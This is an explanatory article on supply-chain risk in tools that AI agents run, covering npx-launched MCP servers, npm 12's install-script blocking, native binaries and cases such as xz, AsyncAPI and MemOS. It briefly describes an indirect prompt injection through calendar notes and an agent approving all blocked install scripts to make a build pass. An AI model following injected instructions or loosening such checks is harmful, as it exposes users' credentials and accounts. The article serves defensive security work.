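# Reviewing install scripts, native binaries and transitive dependencies in software that AI agents run

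## What runs when an AI agent uses a tool, and with whose permissions

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program, called the harness, that carries out what the model writes. The harness runs commands, edits files, calls web services and returns the results to the model. It also decides which commands need a person's approval. A tool is any program that the agent starts or calls to do its work. Most tools consist largely of code that neither the user nor the tool's author wrote. Programmers have shared code this way for decades, and it has always been risky because a stranger's code, once it runs on a machine, can usually do far more than its job requires.

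A package is a bundle of code that its author publishes under a name and a version number. A registry stores packages and lets anyone download them. The main registry for JavaScript is npm, and the main one for Python is PyPI. npm is also the name of the package manager, the program that downloads and installs JavaScript packages. Every npm package contains a manifest, a file named package.json, which lists the other packages it needs. The manifest usually gives a version range for each one. For example, `~1.2.3` allows version 1.2.3 and any later 1.2 release. A package that a project asks for by name is a direct dependency, and one that is installed because another package needs it is a transitive dependency. To get the same versions every time, a project keeps a lockfile, which records the exact version and hash (a fingerprint of the contents) of every package.

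Besides ordinary commands, agents commonly get tools through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers and agent skills. MCP is a shared format for requests between harnesses and tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. Some MCP servers run on a company's machines, while others run on the user's own machine and may execute any code, according to Red Hat's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the harness gives the model when a task needs it.

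### A calendar server, step by step

Suppose a user wants an agent to read and create appointments. The server below, tidy-calendar-mcp, is invented. Its configuration has the form that getting-started guides promote, to the annoyance of Chi, in *npx MCP server install is not installation*, whose employer sells a managed registry of MCP servers:

```
"calendar": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "tidy-calendar-mcp"],
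  "env": { "CALENDAR_TOKEN": "..." }
}
```

The command npx runs a package without first adding it to a project. The `-y` flag skips the confirmation prompt, and the command doesn't specify a version. The token, which works like a password for the user's calendar account, is in an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. This is the usual place for it, since local servers should take their credentials from the environment under the protocol's March 2025 authorization rules, as they appear in *Model Context Protocol in OCaml*. The same laptop holds SSH keys in `~/.ssh`, which give access to servers and code repositories, and cloud credentials in `~/.aws`. The invented server has three direct dependencies: the official kit for building MCP servers, a client for the calendar service, and a small database with a compiled component.

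A reviewer needs to distinguish between install, launch and load. The package manager puts the packages in place at install, the harness starts the command at launch, and the running program reads the packages into memory at load. In an ordinary project, a developer installs once and launches many times, but npx installs packages as part of the launch.

In the stdio transport specified by Model Context Protocol (2025), the client (here the harness) launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over the server's standard input and output. The July revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), keeps this transport. A subprocess normally runs under the same account as the program that started it, so the server and any processes it starts normally run as the user.

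npm first has to turn the name into particular files, a step called resolving. According to the npm documentation, a name without a version matches whatever version the local project contains. If the harness happens to start the command inside a repository that already has a package of that name, the repository supplies the code. Otherwise npm looks up the version that the registry marks as latest, reads its manifest, picks a version within the range for each dependency, and repeats this for their dependencies until nothing is missing. Only npm's own code runs at this point. npm does print a prompt before it installs something new, as a guard against mistyped names, but it assumes the answer is yes when its standard input is not a terminal. In the stdio transport that input comes from the harness. Deleting `-y` from the configuration would change nothing.

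Whether a server installs malicious code can depend on when its dependencies are resolved. In September 2025 attackers used a single maintainer's npm account to publish malicious versions of debug, chalk, ansi-styles and 15 other packages. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* points out that the affected packages are indirect dependencies of the official TypeScript kit for MCP servers. A server built with the kit could therefore pick up the malicious versions if its dependencies were resolved while they were available. A narrow version range did not prevent this, because the attackers had published patch releases. Stacklok makes a product that runs MCP servers in containers, and its finding that a "significant percentage" of npm-based servers were at risk rests on a quick scan without figures. The malicious versions were available only briefly, and their code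 mostly targeted cryptocurrency wallets.

After resolving dependencies, npm downloads each archive and compares it with the hash that the registry lists. A match shows that the file arrived intact but is no evidence about what the author put in it. Normally nothing from the packages runs at this stage. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes an exception in which a dependency from a Git repository could include a settings file that replaced the Git program, and so run code even if the user had turned off install scripts. npm 12 refuses Git dependencies by default.

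A package author's code can ordinarily first run during installation. npm unpacks the archives and, in versions before 12, runs every package's install scripts, including those of a dependency four levels below the calendar server. These scripts inherit the environment that npx received. They can read `CALENDAR_TOKEN`, the SSH keys and the cloud credentials, and send them anywhere. GitHub, which owns npm, explains that install scripts appeal to attackers because they don't have to wait for anyone to run the package. Version 12, announced in July in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), runs these scripts only if the user allows them. An npx run has no project manifest in which to record that permission, so the npm manual offers a command-line flag or a personal setting instead.

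npm keeps the installed packages in a cache. Chi writes that npx downloads the code on every start, which is too strong, since npm can reuse a cached copy and has a separate setting that forces a check for updates. Still, nothing in the calendar configuration fixes the version that a fresh installation will use.

npx then finds the server's starting file through the manifest and runs it. The file first imports the kit, the calendar client and the database, which import their own dependencies. Each package can run code as it loads, before the server has answered any requests, and blocking install scripts does not prevent this. All the packages share one process, and JavaScript does not isolate them from each other by default. A text-colouring helper can therefore read the same variables and files as the server and replace functions that other packages rely on. The process also loads the database's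 compiled component at this point.

The server then waits for requests. Whenever the agent calls one of its tools, the server runs its author's code and any dependencies that code uses. Any package may also have left a timer or a network connection running in the background. Code in the server process can now also read the arguments that the model writes and the titles, notes and guests of the appointments. The July 2026 revision of the protocol forbids a server from writing its own requests to standard output, but this rule restricts only messages between the server and the harness. A process opens files and contacts strangers' machines through the operating system, which requires no MCP message.

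The environment variables a server receives depend on the harness. According to Model Context Protocol's *stdio*, the Python kit for MCP includes a function that returns only environment variables that are safe to inherit. A harness that uses this function can keep an unrelated key from the calendar server. The server still receives the calendar token, because the configuration deliberately supplies it, and filtering variables doesn't limit the server's access to files.

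### Permission, authority and ambient authority

No step in this example exploits a flaw. The operating system gives the calendar server the user's access, as it does for programs in general. Miller's (2006) *Robust Composition*, a dissertation on how programs that do not trust each other can work together, uses the card game Solitaire as an example. The game needs some memory, a window and one file for the score. On the systems of the time, it ran with all of the user's access, so it could have deleted any of the user's files or searched their mail for something to sell. Phones have since moved to separate permissions for each app, and macOS prompts the user before a program opens certain folders. But a command-line program on a developer's laptop still gets roughly the same access as Solitaire did.

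Miller distinguishes a program's permission, which is what it may do directly to something it has access to, from its authority, which is everything it can bring about directly or through other programs. In his example, Alice has permission to write to the Unix password file and Bob does not, but Bob has permission to talk to Alice. If Alice writes whatever text Bob asks her to into the file, Bob has authority to write to it without having permission.

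The calendar server is in Bob's position, and the agent is in Alice's. Suppose the agent also has a mail tool that runs on a remote machine and keeps its password there. Nothing the calendar server can read on the laptop gives it access to the mail account. But the agent reads what the calendar server returns, which can include an appointment with an instruction in its notes to send last month's invoices to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, the calendar server has in effect sent mail.

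This is why a list of permissions is a poor basis for trusting a tool. The list is easy to draw up, but it omits the indirect routes. The authority that a program will actually come to have (eventual authority, EA) includes them, but it depends on the behaviour of every program along the way, and Miller counts it as intractable to calculate. A reviewer can calculate larger sets that are certain to contain it. The loosest of them, TA, considers only which programs can reach which others and assumes the worst of all of them. A tighter one, BA, also uses what the reviewer knows about the behaviour of some of those programs. The sets nest:

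EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

The program cannot cause an effect that is missing from TA or BA, except perhaps through covert channels, which Miller's model ignores. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these bounds. Someone who knows nothing about the calendar server's code can rely only on TA, which includes the whole home directory, the network and every tool that the agent might use at the server's prompting. Reading the code can yield a smaller bound, BA. A container that lets the server reach only one internet address shrinks TA whatever the code contains, but the server can still act through the agent as long as the agent reads its replies.

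TA is so large here because of ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro) defines as "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". (The paper uses "authority" more narrowly than the dissertation does, to mean access to a resource.) When a Unix program opens a file, the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under, without the program presenting a credential for that file.

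Miller shows the alternative with two commands that copy a file. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives cp two file names, so cp must already be able to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files and passes them to cat, which could do its work with no other access. Unix still runs both programs with the user's full access, but the cat example shows that a program needs little access of its own when its caller passes the access along with the request. The calendar server needs only one token and one internet address, but it runs with all of the account's permissions. The file system in this example distinguishes only between accounts, so it treats a request from the server author's code the same as one from a helper four levels down.

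Hidden authority is authority that a tool has but that its description, visible source and stated permissions do not show. The invented server's description reads "view and create appointments", its repository holds a few hundred lines of code that do this, and its configuration lists one token. All of this is accurate, but none of it shows that the server can read SSH keys. An experienced programmer would infer that it can, so ambient authority is not necessarily hidden from everyone. It is much harder to infer whose code has that authority.

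### When the agent is the user

Developers have taken the same risk for years by running npx on their own laptops. Using an agent mainly removes chances for a person to check the package first. An agent with command-line access can choose, install and start a package within one task, and if the harness doesn't require approval, nobody sees the package's name before its code runs. A person installing the software may not see much more. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, a proposed change to the Model Context Protocol, describes clients with "one-click" installation that can run embedded commands without the user's review or consent.

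A developer typically adds a package to a project once and gets a lockfile, but the harness launches the calendar server repeatedly from three lines of configuration with no lockfile. Any launch that triggers a fresh installation may bring in code that did not exist when the user approved the tool.

An agent that handles someone's mail, calendar and code needs standing access to all three, and it keeps that access when nobody is at the computer. Chi argues that earlier attacks through npm could reach only what a package could touch in a build step, whereas MCP servers exist to hold credentials and act on accounts. This overstates the difference, since developers kept keys on their laptops long before agents held any.

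Three parts of such software tend to have authority that is easy to miss. Install scripts run before anyone uses the package, so trying the tool out afterwards doesn't show what they did. Native binaries are compiled machine code and may not have been built from the source that a reviewer reads. Transitive dependencies are installed under names that appear in neither the user's configuration nor the agent's command.

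Security engineers have five broad approaches, which can be combined but compete for the same time and patience. The first is to stop packages from running code during installation, except for a short approved list. The second is to trace each binary to its source, using signed statements of which repository and build produced it, and builds that outsiders can repeat. The third is to use fewer dependencies, pin their versions, and wait before adopting any new release. The fourth is to have people or machines examine the code before it runs. The fifth is to limit the files, credentials and network addresses that the tool can reach, on the assumption that some bad code will get past the other four.

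## The case for blocking code that runs during installation

A package manager can install most software just by copying files into place, but most package managers also run some of the code they download, because some packages need to compile a component or fetch a program built for the user's type of machine. The case for blocking this code is that very few packages need to run code during installation, and malware has relied on it heavily.

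### Where installation runs code

An npm package declares its install scripts as shell commands in package.json, named `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall` for when npm runs them. Another script, `prepare`, builds a package from source, and npm runs it on the user's machine if the dependency comes from a Git repository or a local folder instead of the registry.

npm can also start a build that the manifest doesn't mention. A `binding.gyp` file tells the program node-gyp how to compile a package's C or C++ code. If a package contains this file and declares no install script, npm runs node-gyp anyway, and the file may itself contain shell commands. The lockfile does not mark such a package as having an install script, according to npm's *Make install scripts opt-in*, the May 2026 design proposal behind the new defaults in npm 12. A checker that reads only the lockfile would miss it.

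In Python, the risk depends on the format of the download. The installer, pip, normally just unpacks a wheel, which is a ready-built archive. It has to build a source distribution on the user's machine, which means running the author's `setup.py` or other build code. Attackers have favoured this route. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025), an analysis of 370 malicious Python packages, counts 155 instances of code that runs at installation and 25 of code that runs at import.

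A user can tell pip to accept only wheels, but a wheel may contain a `.pth` file. When Python starts, it reads the `.pth` files in its package folder and executes any line that begins with `import`. An attacker's code in such a file therefore runs whenever any Python program starts in that environment, even one that never uses the package.

Rust packages run code when someone compiles them. Cargo, Rust's package manager, compiles and runs a package's `build.rs` program before it compiles the package itself. Procedural macros, which are functions that generate code, run inside the compiler. Both have the user's full access, and Cargo has no option to disable them for a dependency. Developers have been asking for a sandbox since 2018. If an agent compiles an unfamiliar Rust project to check whether its tests pass, all of this code runs before the first test starts. Go's tools compile downloaded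 dependencies without running any of their code, which shows that a large ecosystem can manage without build-time code.

Some code runs without any installation. Editors, coding agents and package managers read configuration files from a project's folder, and several of these files can contain shell commands. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes how the Miasma worm, which steals credentials and spreads through code repositories, used them in 2026. In one repository a commit titled as a routine dependency update added six files. Five of them existed only to start the sixth, a script of 4.3 megabytes that was too big for GitHub's code search to index. Across the whole campaign SafeDep counts seven launchers, for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code, npm, Composer (PHP) and Bundler (Ruby), each containing the same command:

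```
node .github/setup.js
```

Some of the launchers run when dependencies install or tests run. Others run when a developer opens the folder or an agent session starts, usually after a single trust prompt. SafeDep sells protection against such attacks, but anyone can check the commit it describes. Blocking dependencies' install scripts does not stop files already in the repository from running.

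### Few packages need the privilege

GitHub called install scripts the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem" when it announced the change to npm in June 2026, according to *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (The Hacker News, 2026). The usual estimate of how many packages have such scripts dates from June 2021, when *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) collected the manifests of 1.63 million npm packages. After removing placeholders and some abandoned packages, it found install scripts in 33,249 of the remaining 1.49 million, or 2.2%. The rate was similar among the 14,892 most popular packages, where 362 (2.4%) had one. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2.2% figure, and npm's proposal lists newer data on popular packages as something that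 would strengthen its case. The true figure may well be lower now, because many packages have since started shipping compiled programs without a script.

Install scripts can affect most projects even if only a small share of packages have them. A project that installs 500 packages would have about 12 with install scripts if the scripts were as common among them as among the popular packages of 2021.

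Malicious packages usually have install scripts. Zahan and colleagues found one in 3,412 of 3,635 packages that npm had removed as malicious, or 93.9%. Guo and colleagues assembled 6,420 malicious package versions, nearly all from 2021 to 2025. Of these, 81.6% declared an install hook, but a hook in a malicious package can be harmless. The hook itself was malicious in 72% of the versions, which is the better estimate of how often attacks use install hooks. Most of these attacks used `preinstall`. In 21% of the versions, the attack relied entirely on the install script, and no JavaScript file contained malicious code.

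These percentages probably overstate how much harm install scripts do. Each version counts once, so a misspelled package that almost nobody installed has the same weight as a hijacked library with millions of users. The samples also contain only malware that somebody caught, and scanners look for install scripts. Two of the 22 rules in GuardDog, an open-source scanner that Guo and colleagues tested, produced over 90% of its detections, and one of those two looks for abused install scripts. Even so, the gap between roughly 2% of all packages and 72% of known malicious ones is too wide for these biases alone to explain. Blocking install scripts would have inconvenienced few authors and stopped most of the known attacks in the form they took.

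### What npm 12 blocks, and what an approval covers

npm was late to this. Its proposal lists pnpm, Yarn, Bun and Deno as package managers that already blocked dependencies' install scripts by default. LavaMoat, a project that limits what JavaScript packages can do, had also built an add-on called allow-scripts, which turns all scripts off and then runs the ones on a list.

npm 12 came out on 8 July 2026, according to Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*. It blocks the `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall` scripts of dependencies, the node-gyp build that a `binding.gyp` file triggers, and `prepare` scripts from Git repositories, local files and linked folders. It also refuses dependencies that come from a web address outside the registry, as GitHub explains, unless the user allows them. Scripts in the user's own project still run.

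When npm blocks a script, it continues the installation and lists the packages whose scripts it skipped. A stricter setting, `strict-allow-scripts`, makes the installation fail before any script runs if any of them is unreviewed. The default suits a developer who reads the output, but when a harness launches an MCP server through npx, the list may end up in a log that nobody opens.

npm records decisions in the project's package.json, under `allowScripts`. A project might contain these entries (the version number is only an example):

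```
"allowScripts": {
  "canvas@3.1.0": true,
  "core-js": false
}
```

`true` lets the script run, and `false` means someone has reviewed the package and decided against running it. npm blocks scripts from unlisted packages and reports them as unreviewed.

By default, the command `npm install-scripts approve canvas` records approval for only the exact version of `canvas` that is installed. After an update, the entry no longer matches, and npm blocks the new version's script until someone approves it. Users can instead approve a name without a version, which covers every future release. A denial always covers all versions. An entry can list several exact versions, but npm's proposal rules out ranges because a range would approve releases that nobody has seen.

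npm also has to decide whether an installed package is the one on the list. A downloaded package can claim any name in its own manifest, and an alias can install one package under another's name. The proposal therefore matches each entry against the origin that npm itself recorded when it resolved the dependency.

Even when approval is pinned to one version of the package, an approved script may call a program from another package, so the approval in effect extends to code that the reviewer may not have looked at. The script may also download a file whose contents can change while the package's version stays the same.

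Approvals for npx are looser. They go in a command-line flag or a personal setting, and npm's examples for both contain only package names. The proposal accepts that the personal setting cannot pin versions because fine control matters less there. That reasoning doesn't seem to fit how people run MCP servers. If the database inside the calendar server from the earlier example needed to run its install script, the user would allow it by name. Every later version could then run its script too, on a laptop with SSH keys and a calendar token.

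The main package managers compare as follows:

| Package manager | Default for dependencies' install scripts | Does an approval cover later versions? |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | Blocks them and lists what it skipped | No, unless the user approves the name alone |
| pnpm, from version 10 | Blocks them; from version 11 an unreviewed script makes the installation fail | Yes for a name alone, no for an exact version |
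| Bun | Blocks them, except for about 400 packages that it trusts from the start | Yes |
| Yarn, from version 2 | Blocks them, according to npm's proposal | Yes for a name alone |

Accounts of Yarn's default differ, so a project that relies on scripts being blocked should set `enableScripts: false` itself. Bun's built-in list of trusted packages spares users most of the prompts, but as npm's proposal points out, an attacker who takes over one of those packages can reach every Bun user. If a project defines its own list, Bun uses that instead of the built-in one.

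The new default protects only people who use npm 12. Most developers get npm with Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In June 2026, participants in a Node.js discussion were still asking whether npm 12 could be included in versions 24 and 26, which many people already used. npm 11 supports the list of approvals, but it runs unlisted scripts and only prints a warning afterwards.

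### What to check in an install script

The value of an approval depends on how carefully the reviewer has read the script. Suppose an image library declares one script, `"install": "node fetch-binary.js"`. The file uses the operating system, processor type and package version to build a download address on the project's own release page. It then downloads one compiled program, checks the program's hash against one stored in the package, and saves the program in the package's own folder. A reviewer can confirm each of these steps in a few minutes. The script doesn't need to read environment variables that contain credentials, open files in the home directory, or leave a process running. The hash check shows that the program is the one the author meant to deliver, but it doesn't show what the program does.

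Checkmarx's *npm v12 Lifecycle Script Limits* gives a suspect script for contrast. Its `preinstall` command takes the user's GitHub token from the environment and sends it over SSH to a stranger's machine, where it ends up in a file of stolen tokens. (As printed, the command's quotation marks would make a Unix shell send the variable's name instead of its value, but the intention is clear.)

Real attackers are usually less obvious, and the command may only start a JavaScript file, so the reviewer has to read that file and anything it loads. Guo and colleagues describe malicious scripts that send all their output to `/dev/null` so that the user sees nothing during installation. Using a `preinstall` script is itself a mild warning sign because, according to npm's documentation, authors should almost never need to set one.

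A package's name and version number can also be warning signs. Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) describes packages that imitated the names of companies' private packages, all with hooks that ran on installation. One had the version number 100.100.100 so that npm would install it instead of the real internal package. A reviewer should also compare the new version with the last one, since a library that has worked for years without an install script rarely needs one in a minor update.

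Searching install scripts for suspicious keywords is a poor substitute for reading them. Zahan and colleagues searched the scripts in their sample for terms such as `curl`, `wget` and `/etc/passwd`, and found matches in 74 packages, of which only 11 were malicious. Legitimate tools download files too, so the reviewer has to judge where a file comes from and what the script does with it.

### The AsyncAPI compromise

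The main objection to blocking install scripts is that attackers will put the same code somewhere else, most obviously in a file that runs when a program imports the package. NodeSource's *npm v12 Blocks Install Scripts. So Why Aren't You Safe Yet?* says npm 12 removes "the trigger, not the capability itself".

AsyncAPI is a format for describing how programs exchange messages, and its maintainers publish a widely used set of npm packages for it. On 14 July 2026, six days after the release of npm 12, an attacker published five malicious versions across four of these packages within about ninety minutes, according to Microsoft.

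The attacker started with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, that targeted one of the project's automated jobs. The job ran code from outsiders' pull requests where it could access the project's secrets. Someone had demonstrated this weakness in April, and a fix had been under review since May. Less than two hours after the job ran, the attacker was pushing commits as the project's bot, although the public records don't establish how they got its credentials. The project's normal release process then published the packages with valid provenance attestations.

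None of the five versions declared an install script. The attacker had put a loader into a file that each package runs in normal use, such as `index.js`, the main file of `@asyncapi/specs`. When a program imported the package, the loader started a hidden second process that kept running after the program ended. This process downloaded a larger script and saved it in a harmless-looking folder named "NodeJS". The script set itself up to start again later and waited for commands from a remote server. It also contained code to steal credentials from over a hundred environment variables and from files such as SSH keys, but the attacker had switched this part off.

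Installing the packages with `--ignore-scripts`, which turns off every install script, would not have protected a user, and neither would npm 12. Scanners that look for install hooks had nothing to flag, and Microsoft considers the absence of hooks deliberate.

The AsyncAPI attack shows that attackers can do without install scripts, but there was already good evidence of this. Over a quarter of the malicious versions that Guo and colleagues studied had no malicious hook, and those versions came from before npm 12. The AsyncAPI attack does not establish that npm 12 made attackers change their methods, because other package managers and many companies were already blocking install scripts, which gave attackers reasons to avoid them well before July. Attackers also still use hooks, as in the October 2026 attack on Tensorlake's software, which used a `preinstall` hook.

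### What blocking achieves if attackers adapt

npm's proposal answers the complaint that "you're going to run the code anyway" by pointing to machines that don't. A build server may install hundreds of packages just to bundle them into a website. The code of many of those packages will run in visitors' browsers and never on the server, whereas their install scripts would run on the server straight away. The same goes for a dependency that nothing imports. In the Axios compromise of March 2026, the attackers added one solely for its `postinstall` script.

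Blocking install scripts also makes mistakes easier to undo. If a developer types `npm install canvsa` instead of `canvas`, a malicious package of that name can run its install script before the developer notices the error. With install scripts blocked, the package does nothing until a program imports it. The developer may delete it before then, and a scanner or the registry has more time to find it.

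The proposal also argues that an attacker can slip a new dependency into a project through the lockfile, since GitHub hides large lockfile changes by default and few people read them. If install scripts are allowed, the attacker's code runs at the next installation even though no application code refers to it. This argument is weaker when the attacker swaps the version of a package the project already imports, because then no application code has to change.

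These benefits shrink when an agent uses npx, which installs and launches the server in one step. Code that would have run during installation runs seconds later, when the server loads, so the developer has no chance to notice a typing error in between. Blocking install scripts then protects against little more than code in dependencies that the server never loads.

Moving malicious code from an install script to an imported file can even help the attacker. A company may install its dependencies on a build server and copy the finished application to the machines that serve customers. In that setup, an install script runs only on the build server, but code in an imported file also runs in production every time the application starts, with whatever credentials the application has there.

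Blocking install scripts therefore protects build machines and ordinary development projects more than it protects someone who launches tools through npx. It has little downside in either setting, so it is worth doing in both.

### Approval fatigue and noisier signals

OpenSourceMalware's *The Pros and Cons of NPM v12's Security Improvements* (2026) welcomes the change but predicts that developers will undermine it by approving scripts whenever a build breaks, until they do so by reflex. npm makes this easy with `npm install-scripts approve --all`, which approves every pending script at once. An agent with command-line access can run the same command, and has the same reason to do so if it is trying to get a build to pass.

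OpenSourceMalware's best evidence comes from VS Code, which used to run certain commands automatically when someone opened a project folder. Microsoft turned this off by default in January 2026. North Korean attackers kept using the technique because many developers had turned the feature back on, or other tools had done it for them. This shows that a safer default can become less effective over time, but not how many fewer people the attackers reached after the change.

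How quickly fatigue sets in depends on how many packages really need a script. OpenSourceMalware overstates the problem when it says that popular packages such as esbuild, sharp and core-js will stop working until someone approves them. npm's proposal lists esbuild and sharp among the projects that now ship their compiled programs as separate packages, one for each platform. npm downloads the right one like any other dependency, without running any code. The proposal also uses core-js as its example of a package whose script a user might deny. It is not entirely consistent about sharp, which it elsewhere describes as a package that needs to build.

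A proposed change to WordPress's code would block all dependency install scripts for WordPress itself and several of its standard themes, and installation would fail if a new script appeared. The project planned to do this on npm 11 because its move to npm 12 was on hold. If software of that size can be built without approving any install scripts, many smaller projects probably need to approve only a few.

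Approving one exact version of a package protects against a later malicious release, but it means another prompt after every update, which tires reviewers. Approving the package by name avoids those prompts but lets an attacker who takes it over run code during installation without a new approval. Checkmarx warns that a trusted package can turn malicious after approval in this way. The sensible compromise is to keep approvals pinned to exact versions and reduce the number of prompts by removing packages that need approval.

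OpenSourceMalware also expects malware to become harder to recognise. Package developers who can no longer rely on install scripts may fetch their programs indirectly, for instance through a setup command or a loader that contacts an outside server. Five years ago such behaviour was a strong sign of malware, but some of it will now come from honest developers. Attackers may meanwhile move to places that registries and scanners don't monitor, so npm could report less malware without users being any safer.

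The concern has some basis in how scanners work. If GuardDog gets most of its detections from two rules and one of them looks for install scripts, it will have a harder time catching malware without them. But as legitimate packages give up install scripts, a package that still has one, or suddenly adds one, could stand out more. Authors who ship compiled programs as ordinary packages don't need a suspicious loader either.

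### Data that would settle the dispute

The figures on malicious packages predate npm 12, and AsyncAPI is a single case. To find out whether blocking install scripts reduces harm or only moves it, researchers would need to classify malicious releases after July 2026 by what first triggers their code: an install script, an import, a configuration file, or a command the user has to run. A rising share of import-time attacks would not by itself show that blocking had failed, because the share would also rise if install-script attacks stopped and the number of import-time attacks stayed the same.

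It would be more useful to compare how many machines ran malicious code among npm 11 and npm 12 users who installed the same compromised packages. If import-time attacks reach nearly as many machines, the objection is right and the benefit is small. The comparison should treat build servers, development projects and npx separately, because the time between installation and import varies widely among them. It should also include attacks that start outside the registry. Otherwise, a shift by attackers to configuration files would look like an improvement.

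The objection about fatigue needs its own evidence. Researchers can already use package.json files in public repositories to count how many projects approve scripts by exact version, how many approve by name alone, and how often a single commit approves everything. They could also check how quickly a new pinned approval follows each update. If most approvals arrive within minutes and almost no project denies a script, projects are treating the allowlist as a formality.

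## The case for tracing native binaries to their source

Many authors now ship compiled programs in place of install scripts, so reviewers must judge machine code instead of a short script. Reading a tool's source reveals little about a binary unless the binary was built from that source. Supporters of tracing therefore want evidence that links each binary to a public repository and a particular commit (a recorded state of the code).

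### How compiled code reaches a tool

Developers compile code to make it faster or to reuse a library written in a language such as C, Rust or Go. The small database in the invented calendar server has a compiled component that could reach the user's laptop by four routes.

The simplest place for a native binary is inside the package. A Python wheel can contain compiled modules, ending in `.so` on Linux and macOS or `.pyd` on Windows, and an npm package can contain `.node` files. A wheel's filename usually shows whether to expect compiled modules. If it ends in `none-any.whl`, the wheel should work on every platform and normally contains only Python, but an author can still include an executable program as a data file.

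Projects such as esbuild and sharp instead list their separate packages for each platform as optional dependencies. For the calendar server's database, the list might look like this:

```
"optionalDependencies": {
  "tidy-db-linux-x64": "2.4.1",
  "tidy-db-darwin-arm64": "2.4.1",
  "tidy-db-win32-x64": "2.4.1"
}
```

Each of these packages declares an operating system and a processor type, and npm installs only the one that matches the machine. The binary is then a transitive dependency, in a package that the calendar server's author never named.

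A script may also download the binary from the author's release page, either during installation or when the tool first runs. Or the user's machine may compile the component from source code, usually with node-gyp.

| Route | Does a hash in the lockfile cover the binary? | Does the author's code run during installation? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the package | Yes | No |
| Separate package for each platform | Yes | No |
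| Download by a script | No | Yes, unless the download waits until first use |
| Compilation on the user's machine | No, only the source code | Yes |

A hash doesn't show who compiled the binary, or from what. For that, the reviewer needs other evidence.

### Why source review and runtime limits miss it

A reviewer who opens the database's repository sees C code, but the laptop runs a file that someone compiled on another machine. An attacker who controls that machine, or who replaces the file before it reaches the registry, can add malicious code without changing the repository. Software can translate machine code back into something readable, but the compiler has usually discarded the comments and many of the names, so an analyst needs far longer to understand the result than the original source.

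Compiled code also escapes the limits that a language runtime imposes. JavaScript can open a file or a network connection only through Node.js, so a project such as LavaMoat can block a package's network access. A compiled component can make the same requests directly to the operating system. Node.js has an optional permission mode that restricts access to files, among other things, but does not load native components unless the user passes `--allow-addons`, because its restrictions would not apply to them. Limits that the operating system enforces still apply to compiled code.

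Clean source code can still produce a malicious binary, as Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An attacker alters a compiler so that it inserts a back door whenever it compiles the system's login program, and inserts both alterations whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker then deletes the alterations from the compiler's source. Anyone who compiles the clean source with the altered compiler gets another altered compiler. David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, which he presented in 2005, can detect this. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler came from that source and the builds are deterministic, the final output matches the suspect's binary bit for bit. A match is good evidence that the binary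 contains nothing missing from its source, unless the second compiler has the same alterations.

### The xz backdoor

Attackers rarely need a backdoored compiler like the one Ken Thompson described. The 2024 xz backdoor instead combined a build script, a disguised binary and a transitive dependency.

xz is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, and many other programs use its library, liblzma. A contributor under the name Jia Tan spent more than two years sending in useful changes and gained the right to publish releases. In February and March 2024 this person released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with a back door.

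The malicious machine code was in the public repository, hidden in two compressed files that appeared to be test data. Jia Tan put the script that activated it, `build-to-host.m4`, only in the source archive that Linux distributions download for each release. When a distribution built xz on a suitable system, the script extracted the machine code from the test files and linked it into liblzma.

The target was the OpenSSH server, which lets people log in to a machine remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma itself, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified it to report its status to systemd, the program that starts services, through a library that loaded liblzma. The server therefore ran the attacker's code through a dependency of a dependency, and anyone with the attacker's private key could run commands on the machine without logging in. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft,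 reported the back door on 29 March 2024, after he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time. By then the back door had mostly reached test versions and fast-moving distributions.

Someone reading the repository would have been unlikely to find the back door, because the test files did nothing without the script. Comparing the release archive with the repository would have revealed the script, although release archives normally contain some generated files that the repository lacks. A rebuild has to start from the repository that people review, because rebuilding from the release archive would have reproduced the back door.

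### A Go program in an agent's memory plugin

MemOS, made by MemTensor, is a memory system for language models and agents. It is available as a plugin for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. In September 2026, an attacker published three malicious versions of the plugin on npm and one malicious version of the MemOS Python package on PyPI, SC Media reported, citing an analysis by the security company Socket. All four contained sckit, a Go binary compiled for Linux, macOS and Windows.

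The npm plugin ran its binary when the OpenClaw gateway, the agent's central process, started, and again each time the user's prompt made the agent search its memory. The Python version ran the binary on import. sckit searched for SSH keys and credentials to services such as npm, GitHub, AWS and Slack, and the npm plugin also exposed the user's prompts to the attacker. Text inside the binary suggested it might be able to publish more packages with stolen tokens.

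Blocking install scripts doesn't stop a binary that the plugin starts in normal use, but tracing the binary to its source could have stopped this attack. The npm releases came from an account that had previously published legitimate versions. They lacked `gitHead`, a field that records the Git commit, and Socket concluded that they had not come from the project's usual release workflow. If the project had issued signed provenance statements, a user who required one from that workflow would have rejected all three npm versions. Checking for `gitHead` alone is a weak safeguard, because the publisher's own software fills it in and a more careful attacker could have supplied a plausible value.

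### What an attestation, a reproducible build and a rebuild each prove

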